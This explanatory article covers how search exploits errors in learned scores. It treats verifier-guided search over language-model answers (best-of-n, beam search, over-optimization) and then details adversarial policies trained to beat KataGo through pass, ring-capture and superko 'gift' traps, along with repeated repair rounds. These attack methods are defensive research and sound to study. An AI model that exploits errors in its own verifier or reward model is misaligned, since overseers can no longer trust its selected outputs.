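# Empirical evidence that search exploits errors in learned value functions and verifiers

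## How search uses a learned score, and what it means to exploit an error

Many AI systems make decisions by search. They generate candidates, such as moves in a board game, answers to a mathematics problem or designs for a molecule, and keep the ones that look best. They usually cannot judge every candidate properly. A Go program cannot play out each position against perfect opposition, and a language model solving a new problem has no answer key. Instead, a trained neural network gives each candidate a number, called the learned score. The true value is what the score estimates, such as the real chance of winning from a position or whether an answer is correct.

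Learned scores are accurate often enough for search to be very useful. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the strength of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, the program's rating was 5,185. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 75% of games. But networks make mistakes, and a search that keeps whatever scores highest will also keep candidates whose scores are too high. Researchers have studied this mainly in Go programs that lose to specially trained opponents, and in language models that use a learned score to choose or build their answers.

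### What the scores predict

A value network estimates the chance of eventual success from a position or a partial solution. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a single value *v* between −1 and 1. The program trains the network on games it plays against itself. When a game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (*z* − *v*)². *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a successor that also plays chess and shogi. It learns in the same way, except that a draw counts as 0 and *v* estimates the expected result. The score is therefore grounded in real game results, but only for the kinds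 of position that self-play produces.

The counterpart for language models is a verifier, a model or program that judges whether a solution is correct. An outcome verifier learns only from whether final answers are right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to output the probability that a solution is correct. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and the labels count them as correct, so the score contains some error before any search begins.

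A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), human labellers marked steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. The PRM learned from these labels to predict the probability that each step is correct. To compare whole solutions, the researchers scored each one by multiplying its step probabilities, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each scores about 0.60.

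The name PRM is also used for a different quantity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some work defines a PRM as a model that estimates the probability that a partial solution will eventually lead to a correct answer. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, trained theirs this way, running the language model onward from each step and using the results as labels, which in effect produces a value network for text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that labels for correctness do not necessarily show whether a model is on the right path. A true but pointless algebraic identity, for example, should score high for correctness but low for its chance of leading to the answer. Whether a PRM overrates a step therefore depends on which quantity it was supposed to estimate. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in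 *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, keep the name PRM for step correctness and call a model of future success an outcome value model.

### Where the score enters each search

Best-of-n is the simplest method. A language model writes *n* complete solutions independently, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The learned score is used only once, after all the solutions are written. Snell and colleagues used a weighted variant, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. A single overrated solution can then lose to several moderately rated ones that share an answer.

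Beam search applies the score along the way. With a budget of 16 and four continuations per candidate, the procedure that Snell and colleagues describe runs as follows:

1. The language model writes 16 versions of the first step.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best four.
3. The model writes four continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again.
4. Scoring and pruning repeat until the solutions end or the search reaches a limit of 40 rounds, after which the system picks among the finished answers.

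Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, observe that a score that is too low can permanently remove a promising branch, while one that is too high can waste much of the search budget on a spurious one. Best-of-n can also rank a correct solution too low, but only after the model has written it. Lookahead search is a variant of beam search that uses more compute. To judge the current step, it generates a few more steps and uses the score at the end of them.

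Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. In AlphaGo Zero one iteration has four stages:

1. **Select.** The program walks down the tree, at each position taking the move with the largest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of the learned scores found so far beneath that move. *U* is a bonus for moves that the network thinks probable and the search has rarely tried: *U* = *c* · *P* · √(Σ*N*) / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* counts how often the search has taken it, Σ*N* is the total count over all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant.
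2. **Expand.** On reaching a position outside the tree, the program adds it.
3. **Evaluate.** The network scores the new position. This is where the learned score enters.
4. **Back up.** Every move on the path adds one to its *N* and updates its *Q* to include the new score.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 iterations per move in training. When the search ends, the program at its strongest setting plays the move with the highest count. Go programmers measure search in visits, the number of search steps the program spends on each move. The learned score steers later walks by way of *Q* and decides which move the program plays by way of the counts. MCTS also has some protection that best-of-n lacks. One bad evaluation among a hundred shifts an average by only a hundredth of its error, and when a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search uses the true result under the rules instead of the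 network's estimate. Averaging does not help, however, if the network misjudges all the positions under a move in the same way.

### A rare error in a growing search

Suppose a verifier is nearly always right, but one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer with a top score. If the candidates are independent, the chance that *n* of them include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% with 10 candidates, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. The verifier is the same in every case, and testing it on randomly drawn solutions would show this kind of mistake only 0.1% of the time.

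Suppose also that one candidate in ten is correct, and that correct answers score higher than every wrong answer except the rare overrated ones. The table gives the results for the final answer chosen by best-of-n under these assumptions.

| Candidates | An overrated wrong answer wins | At least one candidate is correct | The system returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 10% |
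| 10 | 1% | 65% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 37% |

A search exploits an error in a learned score if more search makes it more likely that the selected candidate is one the score overrates. This definition doesn't require intention, and it can be tested. An experimenter holds the network fixed, increases the number of candidates, the beam width or the number of visits, and compares each selected candidate's score with its true value, taken from an answer key or a finished game. One overrated selection shows only that the network makes mistakes, so the experimenter has to check whether such selections become more common as the search grows.

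### Three outcomes

Studies report several different results under headings such as "reward hacking" or "over-optimization", and they do not imply one another.

The option with the highest estimated value tends to be overrated, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in business decisions, and the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes its example. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each gets an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option gets, on average, 0.85 less than estimated. The choice does no harm here because the other options are worth the same, but in other cases the effect can hide real harm. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount *e*, when the measurement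 has noise of the same size. Such a change passes a test for improvement only when noise raises its measured effect above zero, and those that pass look better than they are by about 1.53*e* on average.

*Search loses to plain sampling.* In plain sampling, the same language model writes solutions without any pruning. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution is correct. On grade-school problems, PRM-guided beam search started more than 20% ahead when each method produced one solution, and ended about 5% behind when each produced 32. Both methods improved as the number of solutions grew, but beam search improved more slowly. Coverage favors plain sampling because it counts a correct solution even if nobody could pick it out from the other 31. The loss does show that pruning discarded paths that would have led to correct answers. Some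 studies compare beam search with best-of-n instead. Best-of-n also relies on the learned score, so a loss to it shows only that the more aggressive use of the score did worse.

*The true value falls in absolute terms.* In overoptimization in the strict sense, the selected candidate's score keeps rising while its true value stops rising or drops. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy improve up to about 400 candidates per problem and then decline. Such a decline does not always appear within the range that researchers test. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem, and their PRM's lead over a simple majority vote kept widening as *n* grew. Even after a fall from the peak, search can do much better than no search, as in the last row of the table, where 37% is far below 90% but still above the 10% of a single attempt.

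### Random errors and blind spots

The table rests on the assumption that overrated answers occur independently. Joo and Klabjan write a learned score as the true value plus a bias plus noise, where the noise varies independently from one candidate to the next. They add that a real verifier's errors may be correlated across similar partial solutions, and treat that case separately. Independent errors are random, while a blind spot is a systematic error shared by a whole class of similar candidates.

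Errors are "random" here in the sense that knowing the error on one candidate helps little in predicting the error on its neighbours, even though most networks always give the same score for the same input. This is why averaging works. AlphaGo Zero evaluates each position in a randomly rotated or reflected form. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position, so any difference between the versions' scores is error, and averaging over many evaluations removes part of it.

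Averaging several judges' scores reduces noise but removes little of the bias they share. Arbuzov (2026) calculates the effect in *Decision System Engineering* for a panel of judges, which could equally be a panel of language models. If twelve judges have biases that correlate at 0.9, averaging their scores removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges would, while the noise falls to 0.29 of a single judge's.

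A model that is accurate on ordinary data can still be wrong elsewhere. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a straight-line model predicts past outcomes accurately. Optimizing against the model moves the choice away from the cases where its predictions are accurate, to the largest possible treatment, where data are sparse and the real benefit is zero.

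The kind of error also changes the expected effect of a larger search. Suppose the overall rate is still one overrated answer in 1,000, but all the overrated answers fall within one problem in every hundred, where they make up a tenth of the candidates. With 100 candidates, the search almost always fails on that problem and never on the other 99. The failure rate therefore levels off at 1%, whereas with evenly spread errors it would reach about 63% at 1,000 candidates. The flaw would be barely visible in average accuracy.

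### An opponent's search and a system's own search

That calculation doesn't account for an opponent who can choose the problems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy against the Go program KataGo. An adversarial policy is a player that learns to beat one fixed opponent by inducing its mistakes. This player could run KataGo's network on any position, and used it to predict KataGo's replies in its own tree search. It was rewarded for winning the actual game, so training over about a million games reinforced play that led KataGo into mistakes.

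A system's search over its own score differs from this arrangement in almost every way. It maximizes the learned score and gets no information about the true value while it runs. The search normally starts afresh on each new problem, so it does not build up knowledge of where the network is weak. It finds overrated candidates only as a by-product of looking for good ones. In a game, search can even protect the system, because reading further ahead sometimes reaches a position where the mistake is obvious.

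A successful attack therefore proves that an error exists and that a determined search from outside can find it. It does not show whether extra visits make the program more likely to choose overrated moves in ordinary play. Only an experiment that varies the program's own search can settle that. The same test would apply to a network that internally compares several hypotheses before giving an output. The score it uses to rank them would be a learned score in the system's own search, but an experimenter would first have to locate that score inside the network.

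## Training an opponent to beat superhuman Go programs

The best-documented errors in a value network come from KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu introduced in 2019. Wang and colleagues posted an attack on it in November 2022 and added a second, much stronger one before the work appeared at a conference in 2023. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it and analyzed games with it for years, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the weaknesses behind these attacks before.

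KataGo follows the design of AlphaGo Zero. Its network has a policy head that outputs move probabilities and a value head that estimates the chance of winning. Without search, the version that the researchers attacked plays at about the level of a weak professional. They estimate that it becomes superhuman above 128 visits, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points ahead of the top-ranked human. These estimates are approximate because they rely on a chain of matches between several programs.

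### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game.

The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. Players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty point that only their stones enclose. An empty region that touches both colours scores for neither player. Human players usually agree at the end of a game which stones are "dead", meaning that their owner could not save them, and remove those before counting. Under the researchers' rules, the computer instead removes dead stones only where an algorithm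 can prove that the surrounding group is safe.

### How the adversary learns

The adversary makes only legal moves, but the attackers have gray-box access to KataGo, which means they can run its network without seeing the weights. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access.

The adversary trains on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo trained by playing against itself. The adversary's network learns only from the adversary's own turns, since learning from KataGo's turns would teach it to imitate KataGo. The network starts from random weights and is small enough that each evaluation takes about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needs.

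Ordinary MCTS predicts both players' moves with one network, which makes sense in self-play. The adversary needs to know what KataGo will do, so Wang and colleagues changed the search and called the result adversarial MCTS (A-MCTS):

- On the adversary's turns, the search selects moves much as AlphaGo Zero does, using the adversary's own network.
- On KataGo's turns, the search runs KataGo's network and draws a move at random according to the policy head's probabilities.

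The search averages the adversary's own evaluations, made on its own turns, with the results of finished games, and doesn't use KataGo's value head. This version predicts KataGo correctly when KataGo doesn't search, but underestimates its strength when it does. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search on each of KataGo's turns. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the researchers had enough compute to use it only against small searches.

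An adversary that loses every game gets little information about how to win, so the researchers trained it on a curriculum. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to the next opponent when its win rate passed a threshold. The curriculum for the stronger attack had 28 stages. The first 11 used successive versions of KataGo without search, and the other 17 used the latest version with increasing amounts of search, from 2 to 131,072 visits.

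### Passing too early

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest KataGo network playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary encloses one corner of the board and lets KataGo take most of the rest, but leaves some stones scattered through KataGo's area. Human players would call these stones dead, but under the computer rules they stay on the board until KataGo captures them, and the empty points around them count for neither player. KataGo passes without capturing them. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead.

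In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% in every game, but it won only 1.2% of them. The network also predicted that KataGo would win by an average of 134.5 points, when it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. A network can learn to evaluate these positions correctly, since the adversary's own network gave the adversary a 98.6% chance of winning and it won 98.8% of the games. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's network fails because the positions are so unlike those in its self-play games.

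KataGo's value head is supposed to predict the result under the rules in force, and it was badly wrong here. KataGo had trained under these scoring rules at least as often as under any others, and the researchers had switched off its optional features for human-style play. Some observers thought that KataGo was passing as a sensible human would, in a game it had really won, and a human referee might well agree. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, made a similar objection to the first version of the work, writing that its adversaries could not beat KataGo "under realistic judgments".

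A more serious limitation of the pass attack is that a little search defeats it, and KataGo without search is not superhuman. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. It rose to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's search instead of only its policy head, but dropped to 8% when KataGo had 16 visits. At 32 visits, the attack no longer worked. Even a much cruder program, which placed stones at random around the edge of the board, beat the network alone in 45% of its games as White, mostly because White gets 6.5 bonus points for moving second.

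### A ring of stones

To see whether KataGo had other weaknesses, Wang and colleagues forbade it from passing while it still had useful moves, and trained a new adversary against this patched version. The new adversary found a different way to win, which also works against unpatched KataGo. The table shows the adversary's results against unpatched KataGo. The adversary always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
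|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they are uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The gap between them could be due to chance, but both are clearly below 97.3%. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, which is far more search than anyone uses in practice. At that setting KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel, which tends to make it somewhat weaker than running the same number of visits on one thread.

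The attack took much more computation than the first. It used about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training computation, although it used under 2% as many games. Most of the computation went to running KataGo's own search during the later stages of the curriculum. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

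An expert player on the team analyzed a typical game, in which KataGo was Black:

1. By move 10 the adversary has played so poorly that KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%.
2. Around move 20 the adversary starts to build a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, and KataGo's stones come to surround it.
3. From move 74 the adversary slowly encloses those surrounding stones from the outside, with help from its "dead" group. KataGo connects them into a group that loops around and joins up with itself.
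4. Until move 189 KataGo could save the ring with a simple move that even a fairly new player might find. It plays elsewhere, and after that the ring is lost.

Losing so many stones at once decides the game. FAR AI, the research organization where several of the team worked, lists eight example games against KataGo at ten million visits on its page *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so when the trap fails it has almost nothing left.

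KataGo's predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth before settling on a loss. The adversary's predictions change more slowly and are less confident. KataGo is still overconfident at 4,096 visits, as one would expect from a blind spot, because most of the continuations it searches contain the same ring.

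Wu suggested that the network may overrate the safety of ring-shaped groups because it counts the same liberties several times. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to pass information about liberties from stone to stone. In a ring, that information may keep going around, because the network has no way to detect that it has already counted a point. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so self-play would do little to correct the mistake. This remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not trace the whole computation inside the network.

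The researchers took positions containing a ring of stones and changed or moved one or two stones to break the ring, while keeping the best move and the fate of every group the same. KataGo often evaluated the two versions very differently. The researchers then compared the network's internal activity on each pair, layer by layer. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a map of numbers covering the board) differed strongly across the entire board, and earlier layers showed nothing comparable. When the ring was already broken and the researchers moved an irrelevant stone, these channels showed no unusual difference.

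The same channels differed between this KataGo and a later version that Wu had trained partly on positions with rings. The activation evidence covers only a handful of positions, and it doesn't establish that layer 26 causes the error. Differences between the original and retrained networks began to grow several layers earlier, so these channels may only pass on a mistake from an earlier layer. Training on such positions can stop a known adversary, but in *Beyond the Board*, Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) found new adversaries that beat each of the three kinds of defence they tested.

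### A weak player that beats a strong one

Wang and colleagues had their adversaries play people, which showed that the programs do not beat KataGo by being better at Go. FAR AI's *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250 points. The ring-building adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

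The adversary loses to human players whom KataGo beats easily, so general skill does not explain its wins over KataGo. These players do not make the particular mistake that it learned to induce. The comparison is imperfect because the adversary still used KataGo's policy head to predict its human opponents' moves, which must have weakened it somewhat. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the adversaries often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

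As the passing adversary trained against the latest KataGo network, its win rate against a much earlier version fell to about 22%. The ring-building adversary also got worse against a very early, weak version as it learned to beat later ones. After studying the games, the team's expert thought the weak version was probably no better at detecting the traps than the later ones. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save it.

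### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues next ran the ring-building adversary, without further training, against two other programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. These are few wins, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the program it was playing.

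People could use the ring capture more flexibly than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a modified KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. In the one loss, the ring capture worked, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, a handicap large enough for a top human player to beat practically anyone.

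FAR AI reports that Pelrine beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other players have since used the same approach against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore isn't limited to one set of weights, and an attacker who knows about it doesn't need to query the network. Finding the weakness was the hard part, since the researchers did not know about the problem with rings until they had trained the adversary.

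### An earlier attack on AlphaZero

DeepMind researchers had already trained an opponent against one of their own programs. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022; first version April 2020), Timbers, Bard and colleagues wanted to measure how badly a program could do against the opponent best able to beat it, called a best response. Computing a best response exactly is impossible in a game as large as Go, so they trained a network to approximate it. This opponent gives a lower bound on how exploitable the program is, because a better one might win more often.

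The method resembles A-MCTS. During search, the opponent predicts AlphaZero's replies by querying AlphaZero's policy head, and it trains on games in which AlphaZero plays normally with 800 visits. Without a curriculum, the opponent won about 20% of games against a standard AlphaZero. It won about 40% against a variant whose value network had learned from estimates 25 steps ahead instead of final results. This variant won roughly three-quarters of its games against the standard version, so a developer comparing only head-to-head results would have chosen it even though it was easier to exploit.

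Timbers and colleagues report that the learned opponent's win rate rose to about 90% with a curriculum that raised AlphaZero's search from 1 visit to 800. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a win rate of 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Nobody outside DeepMind could test this copy of AlphaZero, and Wang and colleagues estimate that its strength at 800 visits was between that of the world's top 300 players and slightly superhuman. Their own result is therefore stronger evidence about superhuman play, although the basic method is older.

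### Adding stones to a position

Lan and colleagues altered positions from recorded games instead of training an opponent. They added one or two stones that should make no difference, such as a stone deep inside territory that one player already controls, and looked for cases in which the extra stones caused a program to misjudge who was winning or to choose a losing move.

To judge whether the extra stones made a difference, the researchers used KataGo with 800 visits and gave it the best move from the original position as a hint. They counted an added stone as meaningless if it changed this stronger KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points. An attack on the value succeeded if the weaker program's estimate was then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and an attack on the move succeeded if the program chose one that lowered its chance of winning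 by at least that much.

Lan and colleagues tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which adding two stones worked in at least one position.

| KataGo's visits | Value badly wrong | Losing move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
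| 50 | 58% | 68% |

Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, and one failure among them was enough for the game to count. The percentages therefore show that errors exist near most games, but they are weak evidence of how often KataGo would make them. Three amateur players checked a sample of 100 cases and quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They could see that the chosen move was wrong in every case where the program played without search, but in only 70% of cases where it used search, because those mistakes were subtler.

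Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input along with the stones on the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could force KataGo to make a chosen move could make it resign instead. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to steer a program into these positions. They also found that their attacks on the program's choice of move often worked because the network relied too heavily on the last move played. When they averaged its output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58%. Some of the errors therefore come from the artificial history, though a network that evaluated the board accurately would not be so sensitive to it.

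### Whose search exploits whose errors

In all three studies, an external search exploits errors in the program under attack. In Wang and colleagues' study, most of that search took place during training. Searching further ahead during a game added little, and against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. The adversary never used KataGo's value head, so it was not searching for positions that the head overrated.

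KataGo's own search used the mistaken scores, but the attacks generally became less successful as KataGo searched more. The main exception is a test by Lan and colleagues with a single added stone, in which KataGo chose a losing move in 84% of 19 games without search, 100% at 5 visits, 95% at 10 and 21% at 50. The initial rise amounts to three games. Overall, these results give little sign that KataGo's search exploits errors in its own value head.

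However, the falling win rates do not cleanly measure how much search helped KataGo. The ring-building adversary predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, and these predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. At a million visits, KataGo won 9 of the 50 games, but in 5 of those the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers let the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search in those positions, it found the right move in all five. They also gave KataGo more visits on positions from games it had lost, and it often, but not always, found a correct move.

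## Attempts to remove the weakness in Go programs

After the ring attack, KataGo's developer and the researchers behind the attack tried several repairs, each of which also tests a possible cause of the weakness. Extra search should be enough if KataGo only misses a capture a few moves ahead. Training on ring positions should help if the network's earlier training data had too few of them, and a different kind of network should help if the problem is how KataGo's network passes information across the board.

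### Searching longer

The adversary wins less often when KataGo uses more visits, but Wang and colleagues give three possible explanations other than KataGo judging the positions better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, and KataGo plays less like the opponent the adversary trained against. A program that searches more might also just form fewer rings. The researchers compare this last possibility to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, whether or not that person can tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones.

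To remove some of these effects, the researchers tested KataGo on fixed positions. The team's Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that it could still have won. The expert looked for positions with a clear difference between right and wrong moves, because in many others KataGo can make a threat that only postpones the decision. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and recorded which move it ranked first.

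| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The ring is already on the board in these positions and the adversary plays no part in the test, so neither the adversary's poor predictions nor a change in KataGo's style can explain the improvement. However, ten positions are a small sample, and KataGo's search is partly random, so a second run at 1,600 visits might also have corrected a few of the mistakes.

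The ten games came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. The final version had trained against opponents with up to 131,072 visits, and it sets longer traps. The researchers took 25 wins by each version against KataGo at 10 million visits and counted the moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 moves for the older version and 8.4 for the final version. The gap was only three moves in six of the older version's games, but at least five in all of the final version's games.

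Those three-move traps were too short to fool a program with enough search. KataGo found the right move in five of the six positions at 500,000 visits and in the sixth at 2.5 million. More search did not overcome the final adversary's traps. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to this adversary at a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits on each, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other.

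A longer trap is harder to find because fewer visits reach the end of a longer line. Suppose each move on the way to the capture gets a tenth of the visits that reached the position before it. Out of 500,000 visits, 500 would reach the end of a three-move line and five would reach the end of a five-move line. An eight-move line would need 100 million visits for one to reach its end. In practice, MCTS does not divide visits at a fixed rate, because it sends more to moves whose scores improve. But the value head rates the ring as safe until the capture is close, so the scores along the way do little to direct visits down that line.

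Extra search therefore corrects this kind of error only when it reaches the end of the game or positions that the network scores correctly.

### Training on positions with rings

In December 2022, the KataGo project changed its training so that 0.08% of self-play games started from positions in which a ring trap was already under way. The project kept the share small so that KataGo would not lose strength in normal games. Over the first two months, Wu saw large changes in the network's moves and evaluations in many of these positions, although the network learned some arrangements more slowly. Online players kept finding new arrangements, which the project added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

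The repair worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits and 119 of 2,050 at one visit. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received more than three times as much of this training. Both networks are superhuman from about 64 visits. The researchers trained new attackers with the same method as before and found three attacks that worked:

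- **A fixed ring shape.** This attacker continued from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. It builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, possibly because the extra training had left it fewer ways to win.
- **A gift of two stones.** The researchers started this attacker from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet capture rings, to encourage it to explore. It found a weakness that has nothing to do with rings.
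- **A large ring.** The project added positions from the first two attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers then trained this attacker against the May 2024 network, and it learned to build a bigger, oblong ring.

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The adversary sets up a position where KataGo plays a needless move that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back but can't, because doing so would repeat an earlier position. A dead group belonging to the adversary therefore survives, and KataGo loses the game. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

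The table shows how often each attacker beat the two networks. The number of KataGo's visits differs from row to row.

| Attack | KataGo's visits | December 2023 network | May 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 512 | 91% | 0% |
| Fixed ring shape | 4,096 | 65% | 3% |
| Large ring | 65,536 | 35% | 56% |

The first two rows show that KataGo quickly learned to handle attacks once their positions were in its training data. The May 2024 network lost none of 200 games to the gift attacker, but it lost most of its games to the large-ring attacker. The large-ring attacker started from an earlier adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training. Including the earlier adversary's training, it used about 9% as much computation as the network it beat. The researchers stopped training it because games against a KataGo with many visits had come to require a lot of computation, not because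 the attacker had stopped improving.

The last row also shows that testing a network against one attacker can understate its weakness. The fixed-shape attacker had trained for 1,098 GPU-days against KataGo versions up to December 2023, but won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The large-ring attacker won 35% without training against that network. Tseng and colleagues think the fixed-shape attacker had settled by chance on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve.

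Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten KataGo by hand, also tried the new attacks on the December 2023 network. The large ring attack worked on the third attempt, against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The fixed shape attack took more than 20 attempts against KataGo at 512 visits. Pelrine could carry out the gift attack when KataGo used one visit, but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

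KataGo's project added positions after people had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues also tried to run the cycle of attack and repair automatically, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring-building adversary. Each round had two parts:

1. **Defence.** KataGo trained on a mixture of games, 18% against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and 82% against itself. The training stopped when KataGo's win rate against that attacker levelled off.
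2. **Attack.** The attacker then trained against the repaired KataGo, until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its computing budget.

In every round KataGo soon beat the latest attacker in over 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%, even against an opponent that plays Go badly. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier rounds, because their games stayed in its training data. The repairs weakened its general play only slightly. After nine rounds it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at 4,096 visits, but still clearly superhuman.

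Over the nine rounds, producing new attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and producing defences took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. The ninth attacker beat all the versions of KataGo from the middle rounds that had looked safe because earlier attackers did poorly against them. Those earlier attackers had probably just failed to find strategies that existed.

None of the defences was trained against the ninth attacker. This attacker won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits. It also won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had not trained against that network. The two kinds of training had therefore left some of the same weaknesses.

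All nine attackers captured rings, but the rings differed in size, location, and above all the group inside them. For example, the second attacker built a very large inner group, while the ninth built a small diamond of stones. These differences are slight to a person, and anyone who can defend against one version can defend against the others, usually by capturing the inner group in time. KataGo's training carried over much less well from one version to the next.

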